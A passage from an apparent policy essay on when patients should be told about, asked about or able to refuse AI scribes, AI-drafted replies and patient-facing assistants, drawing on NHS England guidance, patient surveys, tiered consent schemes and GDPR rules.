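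The last argument for default activation is that a draft becomes the clinician's own work once the clinician has checked it. NHS England takes this view in its guidance, which makes the clinician responsible for the accuracy of whatever enters the record. Most of the Houston participants agreed that providers should answer for mistakes as long as they remain the main decision-makers. The argument depends on how well clinicians check the drafts, and people tend to become less vigilant with automated systems over time. *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026), a report by England's patient watchdog, Healthwatch, includes an account from a patient, also a health professional, who found a wrong diagnosis that the clinician had missed in an AI summary. The service eventually corrected it and called it a typo. Even perfect checking would protect patients only from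 errors in the text, and would not help a patient who objects to being recorded.

### NHS England's rules for scribes

England has the most detailed official version of default activation with notice. NHS England published its guidance on AI scribes on 24 March 2026, after review by a working group that included the data-protection regulator. It soon moved the guidance to a new website, where the current pages for clinicians (last edited in May) and data-protection staff (last edited in June) keep the same rules.

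Clinicians can rely on *implied consent* to use a scribe for a patient's own care, so they don't need *explicit consent*, an express statement of agreement. Under English confidentiality law, implied consent is inferred from a patient's conduct and reasonable expectations. A patient who describes symptoms to a doctor expects the doctor to write them down, and the same reasoning covers a hospital letter to the patient's own GP. But scribes are new, and NHS England says it isn't reasonable to assume that people know about them. Notice matters because without it the patient has no expectation from which anyone could infer consent.

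Clinicians must therefore tell patients about the scribe at the start of every session, before it starts recording. The suggested wording explains that the tool will record the conversation and draft notes, that the clinician will check them, that the tool makes no decisions about care, and that the recording will be deleted once the notes are accurate. It also refers patients to the privacy notice.

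The suggested script doesn't mention that the patient can say no, or that an outside company may process the recording. NHS England requires services to make people aware of their right to object, but services can do so aloud or in writing. A clinician could therefore comply with the guidance by reading out the script while the right to refuse appears only on a poster in the waiting room. Adding a sentence about that right to the script would fix this and do more for patients' choice than almost anything else in the document.

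If a patient refuses, which the guidance calls *dissent*, the clinician can't use the tool. Dissent is stronger than the separate right to object under data-protection law, which an organisation can override if it has compelling grounds. A patient who refuses ten minutes into an appointment stops the recording from that point and can object to the service keeping or using the first ten minutes, but the scribe has already captured them, so the timing of the notice matters as much as its wording.

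Services should also prepare for refusals by choosing a product that can stop processing when someone objects and making sure that clinicians are ready to write their own notes. Otherwise, a patient's ability to refuse would depend on whether their doctor had time to type. Clinicians should explain what refusing might mean, such as less time to interact or less structured notes. The prospect of less attention from the doctor could, however, lead some patients to accept the AI. Clinicians may try to resolve a patient's concerns, but must respect the refusal if the patient maintains it.

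A patient's silence means very little if they can't understand the notice. When a patient lacks the mental capacity to decide, the clinician should consider whether someone else has legal authority to accept or refuse for them, and whether the patient has ever objected to scribes or similar technology. If neither applies, the decision must follow the patient's best interests. The clinician making that judgement will often be the one who would use the scribe to save typing.

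The guidance covers only individual care, not research or the training or development of AI products, which have different requirements. NHS England also tells services to make sure that suppliers don't use patient data for anything beyond the individual's care, and it leaves clinicians to judge whether a conversation is too sensitive for a scribe. The default therefore covers the processing needed to write the patient's notes but not secondary use.

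The NHS doesn't have to offer an opt-out for most uses of AI, just as it doesn't for digital X-rays or electronic records, but a tool that listens to appointments is the exception (King's Health Partners, 2026).

NHS England's documents don't entirely agree with one another. Its *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products*, a companion for the managers who buy and install scribes, reached its third version in July 2026 and still advises services to teach staff how to "gain permission from patients". Staff trained from it will learn to ask patients, whereas the other document would have them tell patients. The companion also advises services to check whether any groups of patients are hesitating to seek care because they oppose scribes. This is sensible to monitor under a default, since people who stay away don't register an objection.

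### When everyone is used to it

NHS England says that as scribes become familiar, clinicians may not need to tell patients who already know the technology every time they use it. Attendees at the University of Oxford's *Public Workshops to develop Research into Ambient Scribes in General Practice* also thought that scribes would become the norm, whatever anyone felt about them, and one remarked that "our kids probably won't think about it".

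A spoken notice at each visit tells patients that their doctor is recording now, which they can't infer from knowing that many doctors use scribes. It also gives them the chance to refuse. A patient might be happy to have a scribe at a blood-pressure check but want it off when talking about a violent partner. There is a reasonable case for skipping the notice with patients who are already familiar with scribes, since nobody announces the computer on the desk and a regular patient who hears the same 120 words at every visit will stop listening, but the clinician would have to guess who is familiar enough.

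England is far from that point. Healthwatch commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026, and nearly 90% of the 2,795 who had had an appointment in the past year said they weren't aware of a scribe being used. Many of their clinicians probably weren't using one, so the figure doesn't measure how often clinicians break the rule. The 44 stories sent to Healthwatch show that some do, though people with a complaint are more likely to write in. One patient learned about the scribe afterwards and would have told the GP less had they known. The surgery's website said that patients could opt out, but nobody had mentioned it in the appointment. If clinicians stopped giving verbal notice, many patients would have only written notice like this.

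Poll results on this arrangement vary with the question asked. In the Healthwatch poll, 81% wanted clinicians to tell them about a scribe and ask for consent first, while 11% didn't want to be asked each time but did want to be able to opt out. King's College London's *The use of AI in UK healthcare* (2026) surveyed 2,093 adults about four uses of AI in the NHS, and for each use between 58% and 63% said they should be told in advance and given the option to opt out. Digital Health's *NHS AI scribe rollout should include national oversight, report finds* (2026) describes a smaller exercise in which 41 people received information about scribes and discussed them at length. They also wanted notice and an opt-out, though a healthcare AI company commissioned the work.

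Healthwatch's recommendations are closer to default activation than its poll result is. It wants services to tell patients about scribes when they book, and clinicians to respect requests to turn one off, but it doesn't call for opt-in. It interprets the stories as showing that people care most about knowing a scribe is there and being able to refuse it. That is plausible, but 81% of people polled chose an answer that included being asked.

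### Labels on drafted replies

For AI-drafted replies, the closest thing to notice is usually a line in the message. UC San Diego Health began generating drafts in the spring of 2023, earlier than most, and its AI governance committee had to decide what to tell patients with little guidance. Longhurst, Millen and Tai-Seale (2025) explain in *A Call for Disclosure When Using AI for Patient Communications* that the health system chose to add an automatic disclosure. The committee had doubts because clinicians already use other shortcuts and the news might worry patients. These doubts repeat the tool comparison and the suspicion argument.

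Two reasons outweighed them, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Patients may notice replies that AI helped write, particularly if they don't sound like the clinician, and patients who doubt a reply is genuine may trust the doctor less. The first reason will weaken as drafts improve. In a report carried by Medical Xpress (2024), a 70-year-old patient in Denver said his doctor's AI-drafted message "sounded exactly like him". He knew about the AI only because of the label, which he was glad to have. The second reason, however, gets stronger, because patients who can't tell from the writing whether AI was used will have to rely entirely on what the health system discloses.

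Some labels are more reliable than others. The Colorado health system that wrote to the Denver patient adds a similar line, but its doctors can delete it. San Diego made disclosure part of its standard procedure.

By September 2024, about 15,000 doctors and assistants at more than 150 health systems were using the same kind of tool, and officials at several of those systems acknowledged that they didn't tell patients, according to The New York Times' *That message from your doctor?* (2024). The same clinician may use both a scribe and a drafting tool. In the Anchorage Daily News' *Should you trust an AI-assisted doctor?* (2024), Christopher Sharp, a Stanford doctor, tells a patient about his scribe before it starts recording. He also uses AI to draft replies to patients' messages, including suggested treatment advice. He can mention the scribe during the appointment, but patients who receive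 a drafted reply learn about the AI only if the message or the health system discloses it.

San Diego's label is better than no notice. A patient who sees it can read the advice more carefully, ring the clinic to check it, or ask the doctor whether they agree with it. But it comes too late for the patient to refuse the use of AI. A participant in *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked about portal messages, wanted to know about the AI beforehand and have a chance to think about it.

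The first label serves as advance notice of the second draft. To give the patient a choice, the message would also have to say how to object, and the objection would have to reach the software before the patient next wrote in. A setting on the patient's record that stopped the model from drafting would be enough, but a clinician's decision not to use the draft would come after the model had processed the message. Adding this setting is much less work than asking every patient for permission, and it would add a right to refuse to the notice San Diego already gives.

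### Outside suppliers, and AI that does the talking

The comparison with ordinary tools is weaker when the tool sends data elsewhere. Sutures and textbooks don't transmit information about the patient, but an AI scribe may send a recording of the whole conversation to a company the patient has never heard of. Still, outside laboratories test patients' blood and outside companies run hospitals' record systems, and few doctors ask permission for either, so using a supplier doesn't by itself invalidate the comparison.

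A supplier does roughly what a laboratory does if it works only on the hospital's instructions and deletes the recording when the notes are done. If it keeps recordings to improve its product, the patient is contributing to something other than their own care, and the comparison no longer helps. NHS England's case for implied consent therefore depends on its exclusion of product training. In its companion guidance, NHS England admits that services have limited control over how externally hosted models handle data. Patients can't inspect the contract, so under a default they are trusting the service to have negotiated it well and to check that the supplier keeps to it.

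Unlike a suture, a scribe can also change how the patient behaves. Like many patients in the New York survey, Hassey and Gooch expect some people to hold back once they know a scribe is running. Notice can therefore cause some of the harm that supporters of opt-in fear. Withholding notice would avoid that harm only by getting patients to say things they would otherwise have kept back, which is what the patient who wrote to Healthwatch complained about. A right to refuse helps only if patients feel able to use it, and Healthwatch found that some people won't ask a clinician to switch the scribe off and may avoid sensitive topics instead. Clinicians can spare them from having to ask by offering to turn it off when such a topic comes up.

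Most of the argument against disclosure no longer applies once the AI itself speaks to the patient. Hatherley limits that argument to systems that support a clinician's decision, and Cohen's list consists of things that inform a doctor's judgement. When an assistant answers a patient directly, no doctor is using it as a tool, and often nobody reviews the answer before the patient reads it. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* accepts that many background algorithms need no separate consent form, but says that patients should generally know when a chatbot is talking to them. They should also be able to refuse it where a reasonable alternative exists, without unjustified delay or worse care.

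A health service that wants its assistant to answer patients first would do better to compare it with a member of staff. Surgeries already put a receptionist or a nurse between the patient and the doctor without asking permission. The nurse says who they are, and the patient can ask for the doctor. The service could claim to offer the same if the assistant is clearly labelled and patients have a working way to reach a person. But a nurse has a professional licence and is personally accountable for mistakes, and the patient has a fair idea of what a nurse can do. The claim also depends on how quickly patients can reach a person. If staff reply the next day and the assistant replies at once, many patients who would rather not use it will use it anyway.

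## The case for matching the choice to the task

Opt-in is better suited to an assistant that talks to patients, and default activation with notice to drafted replies. Some writers conclude that how much say patients have should depend on what the AI does. On this view, a clinic that uses AI for routine administration, such as booking, only has to tell patients. For notes and replies that a clinician checks, it should also give patients an easy way to object. It should get the patient's agreement first when the AI converses with the patient, when the subject is sensitive, or when the data will be used for something beyond the patient's care.

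Patients' wishes also vary by task. EMARKETER's *Patients want more say in how healthcare providers use AI* reports that in the Pew survey of June 2026, 81% of American adults wanted providers to explain the use of AI for making a diagnosis, 80% for explaining lab results, 72% for taking notes and 56% for scheduling an appointment. EMARKETER, a market research firm, suggests notifying patients about routine administration, letting them opt out of tools that record or process sensitive information, and discussing AI openly when it bears on diagnosis or treatment. Wanting an explanation isn't the same as wanting a veto, though 63% also wanted more control over AI in their care.

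More than half wanted to know about the use of AI even for scheduling. Heart patients in *Patient information needs for transparent and trustworthy cardiovascular artificial intelligence* were less concerned about scheduling. Of the 42 surveyed, 28 thought it important to hear about every use of AI in their care, but some said in focus groups that they didn't need to hear about scheduling. A line on the booking page disclosing the AI costs a clinic almost nothing, so it can satisfy both groups.

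### Two published schemes

In 2025, Mello and her Stanford colleagues Danton Char and Sonnet Xu published a scheme for deciding when AI tools need patient consent or notification. As Stanford Law School's critical commentary *Consent All the Way Down* describes it, a hospital considers how likely a tool is to cause physical harm, and how much patients could do if they knew about it, either by refusing the tool or by behaving differently. Tools that score high on both need consent, those that score high on only one need notification, and those that score low on both need neither. Mello and colleagues recommend notification for AI-drafted emails because patients who know that AI drafted an email may be readier to question an odd sentence in it.

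According to Stanford Health Policy, the scheme covers only tools with human oversight because autonomous AI was rare in health care. That limit was reasonable in mid-2025, but it leaves out assistants such as PatientGPT, for which the case for opt-in is strongest.

Stein, Udaiyar and colleagues (2026), in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency*, cover autonomous tools as well. They propose three tiers:

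| | Disclosure | Assent | Informed consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the patient receives | Written notice, for instance on a website | Spoken or written notice with a request for agreement | A discussion of risks, benefits and alternatives |
| What the patient does | Nothing | Agrees or declines | Consents or refuses |
| Comparable care | Routine diagnosis and treatment | A physical examination | Surgery |
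| Which AI | Reliable tools with well-protected data | Moderately reliable tools, or tools that handle sensitive data | Less reliable tools, and tools that act alone or that clinicians tend to follow unchecked |

Stein and colleagues put ambient scribes in the assent tier because scribes record sensitive conversations and their mistakes can affect later care. A tool that would otherwise need only disclosure can move up to assent if the supplier keeps the data or patients can't easily correct what the AI wrote about them.

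The tier also goes up if refusing the AI would harm the patient. When someone declines a scribe, the doctor types the notes and the patient is no worse off, so a simple request is enough. Stein and colleagues contrast this with a chatbot proven to make psychotherapy more effective for major depression. A patient who turns it down may do worse, so the clinic owes them a full discussion before accepting the refusal.

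The scheme draws on interviews with 20 mostly white, highly educated members of patient and family advisory councils in one American hospital network. On a five-point scale, their average agreement was 4.48 that all patients should be informed about AI in their care, but 3.33, close to neutral, that patients should be given an opt-out. The upper two tiers therefore rest more on the researchers' reasoning and ordinary medical practice than on the interviews.

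*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (2026) suggests that patients may not need individual notice when AI only corrects the grammar of text a clinician has approved, but that they should know when they are using an interactive chatbot. A tool that composes a whole reply from the patient's record does much more than correct grammar, even if both tools are used in the same inbox. *The ACPGBI AI taskforce report* (2025), from an association of bowel surgeons in Britain and Ireland, recommends separate layers of consent for treatment, for data use and sharing, and for the development of AI tools. A patient could then consent to treatment but not to the development of AI tools.

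### When a patient says no

Any scheme that lets patients refuse AI has to settle what they get instead. In *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026) start with a patient who asks a doctor not to use a language model to suggest diagnoses and treatments. They think the patient may be making a negative claim, that the institution should stop doing something, such as sending the patient's data to an outside company, or a positive claim, that it should provide something, such as staff and time for a service without AI.

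Temsah and colleagues consider the negative claim, to refuse AI, strong, particularly when it concerns privacy or an automated decision with serious consequences. Patients have well-established rights over their bodies and health information, but a less clear right to choose which tools a doctor uses to think. The positive claim, to be given an alternative without AI, is weaker because other patients need the same staff and money. A hospital that respects refusals is therefore not obliged to run a complete second service without AI.

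They suggest six steps for the clinician:

1. Find out what the patient means by AI and what worries them about it.
2. Explain whether a model contributes materially to diagnosis, treatment, notes or other parts of care, and whether identifiable information leaves the institution.
3. Work out which uses the clinician can avoid without making care unsafe or taking a disproportionate share of resources.
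4. Describe the alternatives and their drawbacks, such as a slower review or the lack of an equivalent service.
5. Record the conversation, the patient's reasons and the agreed limits.
6. Follow the patient's preference where feasible, without assuming that it creates a right to a parallel service.

Asking what a patient objects to may resolve many cases. A patient who says "no AI" to a scribe may mind a company holding the recording but not the doctor dictating into speech-recognition software. The question also matters because some refusals rest on evidence. Temsah and colleagues point out that people left out of a model's training or testing have good reason to doubt that it works for them.

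The fourth step is harder to reconcile with the rest of the paper. Temsah and colleagues say that refusing AI shouldn't disadvantage patients or reduce otherwise appropriate care, yet they accept that a patient who refuses may wait longer or find no equivalent service. They probably mean that a hospital mustn't penalise the patient but needn't make up for every difference. A patient who waits three days for a reply that others get in a minute will still feel disadvantaged.

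### Whether a service must keep a human alternative

Respondents to a British survey raised the same problem. Smith and Ives (2025), in *Developing professional ethical guidance for healthcare AI use (PEG-AI)*, asked 42 people, mostly patients and health professionals, to rate possible rules for clinicians. For the rule that patients with mental capacity can reject AI in their care, 18 chose "essential" and nine "important". Some doubted that the rule would achieve much. "If they say no, then what? No treatment?" one wrote about consent. Another imagined AI becoming the standard way to read scans while human readers lost the skill or disappeared. A third said that without an equally available option, refusing is "not really a right that can be enacted". The sample was small and self-selected, so the counts are weak evidence of public opinion, but the objection doesn't depend on how many people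 share it.

*Barriers and facilitators to healthcare artificial intelligence adoption in Wales* (Pruski, Rollings and Withers, 2026) reports that a member of the public in one of its four focus groups wanted to be able to refuse AI but doubted this was practical, since nobody tells a hospital not to send their information through Outlook. The comparison fits software used throughout a hospital, but it fits an AI scribe less well, because a doctor can leave the scribe off for one patient without affecting anyone else.

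Other writers expect more of hospitals than Temsah and colleagues do. *Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* (2026) advises telling families that declining a tool doesn't remove access to usual care. A hospital can easily promise this while usual care exists, but Temsah and colleagues' distinction becomes unstable once usual care is gone, because a hospital can turn one kind of claim into the other. A patient who asks to keep phoning a nurse is asking the hospital to leave an existing service in place. If the hospital closes the nurse line after installing an assistant, the same request becomes a demand for staff it no longer employs. A fair rule would have to consider who removed the alternative and why, as well as what providing it would cost today.

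How hard it is to offer an alternative to AI depends on the task. If a patient declines an AI scribe, the doctor can type the notes, and if a patient declines AI-drafted replies, a clinician can write them from scratch. Both take time, but neither needs a separate service. Replacing an assistant that answers patients around the clock is expensive, because a person has to be on duty at those hours. A hospital that never offered a 3 a.m. chat before could reasonably refuse to staff one for a few objectors, but it has much less excuse for letting their daytime messages wait longer than they did before the assistant arrived. The hospital also has to plan for the simpler alternatives. If it shortens appointments on the assumption that everyone accepts the scribe, typing notes becomes hard to fit in too.

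### Explaining in layers

The amount of explanation can vary as well as the amount of choice. Li, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing misdiagnosis in AI-driven medical diagnostics*, propose a layered format that takes 60 to 90 seconds. The clinician first says in one sentence that an AI system will assist and that a human remains responsible. The patient then gets a 30-second "AI Fact Label" in plain language, covering the tool's purpose, its main limits and any groups for whom it may work less well. Anyone who wants more can follow a link or scan a code. Finally, the clinician asks the patient to explain in their own words what the AI adds and what its limits are, a technique known as teach-back. Patients can also choose a human-only route without penalty.

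Li and colleagues wrote this for diagnostic tools and present no patient data, so the timing is an estimate. It looks optimistic next to the experience of one rural walk-in doctor in *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* (Huang, Jelich and colleagues, 2026), a study of 17 family doctors in the Toronto area. That doctor usually spent two to five minutes of a 10- to 15-minute visit explaining a scribe to a new patient. If patients read the label first, they would spend some of that time in the waiting room instead.

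Teach-back is the most valuable layer because it gives the clinician some evidence that the patient has understood. It also takes time, so busy clinicians will be tempted to skip it.

Whoever designs a layered notice decides what most patients never read. In the New York study by Lawrence and colleagues, the fuller description of a scribe cut the number of patients who agreed to it from 84 of 103 to 57. If a clinic puts the facts about data storage and suppliers behind a link, many patients will agree to something they would have refused. The facts most likely to change a patient's answer belong in the first sentence or on the label, even if the clinic would rather leave them for later.

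### Yes for some visits, no for others

Lawrence and colleagues' partial opt-in applies the same idea to a single tool by letting a patient accept a scribe for routine visits but not for mental health. Of their 103 patients, 65 were comfortable with AI producing routine notes, 44 with AI supporting treatment plans and 31 with AI supporting diagnosis. A patient could reasonably accept AI for notes and refuse the other two uses in the same appointment.

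Doctors already do something similar informally. Some doctors in Huang and colleagues' study left the scribe off in very sensitive appointments without mentioning it, because they didn't want to add to the patient's stress. Some in New York relied on a "gut feeling" about who would dislike it. This spares patients an awkward question but makes the choice for them, and doctors can guess wrong either way. One Toronto-area doctor said that patients with mental health problems felt more heard when the doctor wasn't typing. A clinic that banned scribes from every conversation about depression would take that benefit away from patients who want it.

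Asking patients is better than guessing what they want, but clinicians don't always ask. In *Clinician and simulated patient perspectives on ambient AI scribes in psychiatric consultations* (2026), only two of eight clinicians said they had sought permission to record. Actors played the patients, so the clinicians may have taken less care than they would with real ones. One actor recalled playing a woman who worried about what her in-laws would say if they knew she had seen a psychiatrist. Any record of the visit would worry a patient like that, and a full recording would worry her more.

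### One patient's day

Suppose a clinic applies this approach to Ruth, who takes tablets for high blood pressure and has felt low for months.

| Contact | What the AI does | What the clinic tells Ruth | What the clinic asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking online | Finds a slot and sends reminders | A line on the booking page | Nothing |
| Message to her doctor about tiredness | Drafts the doctor's reply | A notice beside the message box, and a label on the reply | Nothing, but a setting lets her stop the drafting |
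| Same question to the portal assistant | Answers her directly | That it is AI, and that no clinician reads the answer first | Whether to start, and whether it may read her record |
| Visit about depression | Records the visit and drafts the note | One sentence and a short label, including where the recording goes | Whether to switch the scribe on |
| After the visit | Supplier would use the recording to improve its product | Who would keep it, and for how long | A separate yes or no, with silence counting as no |

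A clinic that used opt-in throughout would also have to ask Ruth about the booking system and the drafts, which matter less to her than her record and the recording. She is more likely to read the questions if there are fewer of them.

The categories don't always predict how sensitive the information will be. If the booking form has a box for the reason for the visit and Ruth types "depression", an administrative tool now holds highly sensitive information. The clinic could remove the box or keep its contents away from the AI. Her message about tiredness might mention her mood too, and the drafting software would read it before anyone could classify it as sensitive. A tick box would let her keep a particular message away from the AI before she sends it.

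A similar problem arises if Ruth books the visit for her blood pressure and brings up depression halfway through. The doctor should then offer to stop the recording, but the offer would come just as Ruth has started to talk about something difficult. Patients in Huang and colleagues' study sometimes asked for this. One man wanted the scribe off for a very sensitive issue even though the doctor promised to delete the recording. Ruth may not feel able to ask, so it is safer to tell her at the start that she can have the scribe off for any part of the visit.

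### Who assigns the tier

Hospitals would normally decide which tier a tool belongs in, and they have a stake in the result. Stein and colleagues leave the decision to each health system's governance and risk tolerance, so two hospitals could treat the same scribe differently. A stronger objection, raised against Mello and colleagues' scheme in Stanford Law School's commentary, is that a hospital that can't assess a tool properly will tend to choose the category that requires no action. In a 2025 survey cited in the commentary, only 8% of health care organisations were very confident that they could identify emerging AI risks.

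The commentary also finds a circularity in how Mello and colleagues assess risk. They allow a hospital to rate a tool as low risk if a human is likely to catch its errors, but acknowledge that people often defer to the machine. Stein and colleagues partly address this by moving tools whose output clinicians tend to accept without checking into the informed consent tier. To apply that rule, however, a hospital would have to admit that its clinicians don't check the drafts carefully.

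The commentary goes further and doubts that patients can judge such tools at all. It proposes that competent intermediaries evaluate AI for them, but concedes that these intermediaries don't yet exist in health care and that there is almost no research on whether patients understand AI disclosure forms. Independent evaluation would help under any arrangement. But while an expert can tell Ruth whether a scribe is accurate, she still has to decide for herself whether she wants to be recorded talking about depression.

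An outside body could reduce hospitals' discretion by fixing the tiers, as NHS England has done for scribes by setting one rule for the whole service, though individual clinicians there still judge which conversations are too sensitive.

### When a tool gains functions

Software changes after a hospital has classified it. A member of the public in Pruski and colleagues' study imagined that if paracetamol were an AI, in five years it would relieve pain and also do something else that nobody quite understood. A scribe that starts to suggest diagnoses would be a milder example. In the New York figures, 65 of 103 patients were comfortable with the original function and 31 with the new one.

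*Ethical and legal challenges of integrating artificial intelligence into paediatric surgery* recommends a new discussion, and fresh consent where appropriate, when an update materially changes a tool's risk or capability. Stein and colleagues' criteria would have required fuller consent for Alan's assistant Mo once physicians stopped reviewing every message, but Alan's terms treat continued use as sufficient consent.

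Changes can also justify asking patients for less. Stein and colleagues would accept assent for a highly reliable tool even where the clinical stakes are high, so a scribe with a good record over several years might need less explanation than it does now. A hospital would need evidence from its own patients to justify explaining less, since the hospital itself benefits from asking fewer questions.

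Setting the tier for each function rather than for the whole product would make changes easier to handle. Ruth's consent to note-taking would stay valid, and the diagnostic suggestions would stay off until she agreed to them. This only works if the supplier lets clinicians switch functions on and off for individual patients, and Ulizio and colleagues heard in Houston that this may not be possible with every model.

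## When health-data law requires consent

Whichever tier a hospital chooses for a tool, it must comply with health-data law, which requires consent less often than many patients would expect. In the European Union, England and the United States, a health service can usually use AI for a patient's own care without consent if it meets its other duties. Consent matters much more when a supplier wants the data for its own purposes, or when the organisation running the AI isn't the patient's doctor or hospital.

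### A ban with exceptions

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and the United Kingdom kept its own version after leaving the EU. The GDPR covers any processing of personal data, which includes recording a voice, sending a message to a model and storing the answer. Article 9, *Processing of special categories of personal data*, bans processing health data unless one of ten exceptions applies.

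Two of the exceptions matter most for patient communication. Article 9(2)(a) lifts the ban when the person has given explicit consent for one or more specified purposes. Article 9(2)(h), the care exception, lifts it when the processing is necessary for diagnosis, treatment or the management of health services, under a law or a contract with a health professional. Article 9(3) also requires the person who processes the data, or takes responsibility for it, to be bound by professional secrecy.

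An organisation also needs one of the six grounds in Article 6, which apply to all personal data. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023, in a case about a German medical service that had assessed whether one of its own employees was fit for work. The British text of *Processing of special categories of personal data* now includes the requirement. A public hospital will usually rely on Article 6(1)(e), which covers tasks in the public interest. A private clinic is more likely to rely on its contract with the patient or on its legitimate interests.

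Whether the care exception covers AI depends largely on the word "necessary". The Court of Justice asks whether an organisation could achieve its purpose just as effectively in a way that intrudes less on privacy. Doctors long treated patients without recording them, and a clinic that turns the AI scribe off for anyone who refuses evidently can still treat them. But clinics have to keep notes, and a scribe is one way to do that. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, advises that processing must be more than useful, though it need not be essential, and must be a targeted and proportionate way of achieving the purpose. By that test, a scribe that deletes the audio once the doctor has checked the note looks defensible. An assistant that reads ten years of records to answer a question about a sore knee is harder to defend, because the GDPR also limits organisations to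 the data they need.

Article 9(4) lets each EU country add its own conditions for health data. France, for example, requires companies that host health data on behalf of care providers to hold a special certificate. A hospital group operating in several countries can't assume that one legal analysis covers them all.

### What counts as consent

Article 4(11) of the GDPR defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, given through a statement or a clear affirmative action. Under Article 7, the organisation must be able to show that the person consented. If the request for consent is part of a document that also covers other matters, it must stand out from them and use plain language. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether consent was freely given must also consider whether the organisation made a service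 conditional on consent to the use of data the service didn't need.

The GDPR's standard for consent overlaps with informed consent in medical ethics, but the GDPR requires information that people can understand, while informed consent also depends on whether the patient did understand it. An organisation could meet the legal standard with a clear screen that most patients skip.

For health data, consent must also be explicit. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, said in its 2020 guidelines on consent that a person can give explicit consent by signing a statement, filling in an electronic form or ticking "yes" on a screen. The text has to express agreement, as in "I consent to the processing of my data". A line such as "It is clear to me that my data will be processed" isn't enough, because it only acknowledges what will happen. A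 spoken statement can count too, but the organisation may struggle to prove it.

In 2019 the Court of Justice ruled on an online lottery run by Planet49, a German company. The entry page had a pre-ticked box accepting tracking cookies, and players had to untick it to refuse. The court held that leaving the box ticked wasn't consent, because a player might never have noticed it or read the text beside it. It also held that pressing the button to enter the lottery didn't count as agreeing to the cookies.

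By the same reasoning, a hospital can't treat a patient's silence as consent under the GDPR, and a patient who presses "start chat" hasn't agreed to let the model read their record. Under the ruling, a hospital can still run a scribe by default if it relies on the care exception and doesn't describe the patient's silence as consent.

### Why regulators steer hospitals away from consent

The GDPR's recitals guide how courts read its articles. Under Recital 43, consent is unlikely to be free where there is a clear imbalance of power, particularly if the organisation is a public authority. Public hospitals are public authorities, and their patients are often ill and have nowhere else to go. In a 2019 opinion on clinical trials, the EDPB advised that people who are in poor health or dependent on an institution often can't give valid consent under the GDPR, even when they have validly agreed to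 take part in the trial.

The recital doesn't rule out consent, since it concerns specific situations. The EDPB also accepts that public bodies can rely on consent where people can refuse without being disadvantaged. Whether consent is valid can therefore depend on the quality of the human alternative. A hospital could rely on consent for an optional assistant if patients who declined could reach a person just as easily. If declining meant waiting three days for a reply, the consent of patients who agreed would be open to challenge.

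If a patient consents to an AI scribe and later withdraws, what the hospital did before the withdrawal stays lawful, but it must then stop. The patient can also ask it to erase the data, unless it has another legal ground for keeping them. The hospital has to keep the clinical note whatever the patient decides, so it needs another legal ground for the note from the start.

The hospital can't fix this by asking for consent and falling back on the care exception if the patient refuses. The Information Commissioner's Office considers it misleading to ask for consent when the organisation would process the data anyway, because the person has no real choice. For the same reason, the EDPB does not let an organisation switch to another ground when consent turns out to be invalid.

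### An opt-in that isn't legal consent

A hospital that relies on the care exception to use patient data can still ask patients to switch the AI on. Article 25 requires organisations to build data protection into the design of their systems, and keeping the AI off until the patient switches it on is a good way to do that.

The wording has to match the legal position. "Start with the AI assistant", beside a short explanation of what the assistant reads, describes a choice about how to get help. "I consent to the processing of my health data" leads the patient to think that the processing is lawful only if they agree. If the hospital doesn't legally need that consent, and keeps the conversation in the record after the patient withdraws it, the patient has reason to feel deceived.

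Hospitals provide such a switch voluntarily and can remove it. A service that relies on the care exception can move to default activation with new notices and an updated risk assessment, whereas one that relies on explicit consent must first find another legal ground and tell patients. Patients' choice is therefore more secure when consent is the legal ground, though hospitals have good reasons not to rely on it.

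### When software makes the decision

Article 22 is the clearest case where consent may be unavoidable. It restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision uses health data, the care exception isn't enough, and the organisation needs either explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

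A scribe doesn't come under this rule because, as NHS England points out, it helps a professional write notes and makes no decisions about care. An assistant that only answers questions probably doesn't either, but one that decides, with no human involved, whether a patient gets an appointment today or next week might well. Adding a member of staff at the end may not avoid the rule. In 2023 the Court of Justice held, in a case about a German credit-scoring agency, that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank that receives it relies on it heavily. A court could reach the same conclusion about a triage assistant if nurses almost always follow its ranking.

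### Duties on either ground

A hospital must tell patients why it is using their data and on what legal ground, who receives the data, how long the hospital keeps it and what rights patients have, even if it doesn't rely on consent. A sentence such as "we may use AI to improve our services" doesn't satisfy this duty because it doesn't mention a supplier or a storage period.

Under Article 21, people can object when the organisation's legal ground is a public task or legitimate interests. They can't use this right when it relies on a contract, and when it relies on consent they withdraw that consent instead. Two patients who dislike the same scribe could therefore have different rights, depending on whether their clinic is public or private and which ground it chose. Patients are unlikely to know this, so a policy of respecting every refusal is easier for them to understand.

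Article 28 requires a written contract with any processor. Under the contract, the supplier may act only on the hospital's documented instructions, must keep the data confidential and secure, must get permission to bring in subcontractors, must delete or return the data when the service ends, and must let the hospital check that it complies. Many AI products are built on another company's model, so the hospital has to know about that company too.

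Before a hospital processes data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, it must assess the impact. NHS England, which provides a template for these assessments, considers one very likely to be legally required for an AI scribe, because scribes process sensitive data on a large scale with technology that the public doesn't yet understand well. Patients rarely see the assessments, but completing one makes a hospital answer the questions a careful patient would ask, such as where the audio goes and what happens when someone objects.

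Patients can also ask for a copy of their data, which for an AI scribe includes the audio and transcript as well as the final note. NHS England advises organisations to pause deletion when such a request arrives and to respond within a month. A patient who wants to check the scribe's note against what they said has to ask quickly, because a well-run service deletes the recording once the clinician has approved the note.

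### Using the data to build the product

The care exception doesn't cover using patient data to improve a company's scribe, even if the better scribe would help later patients. Article 5 requires organisations to collect data for specified purposes and not to use them in ways incompatible with those purposes. A supplier that trains its product on consultations therefore needs its own Article 6 ground and its own Article 9 exception, and the hospital needs a ground for sharing the data.

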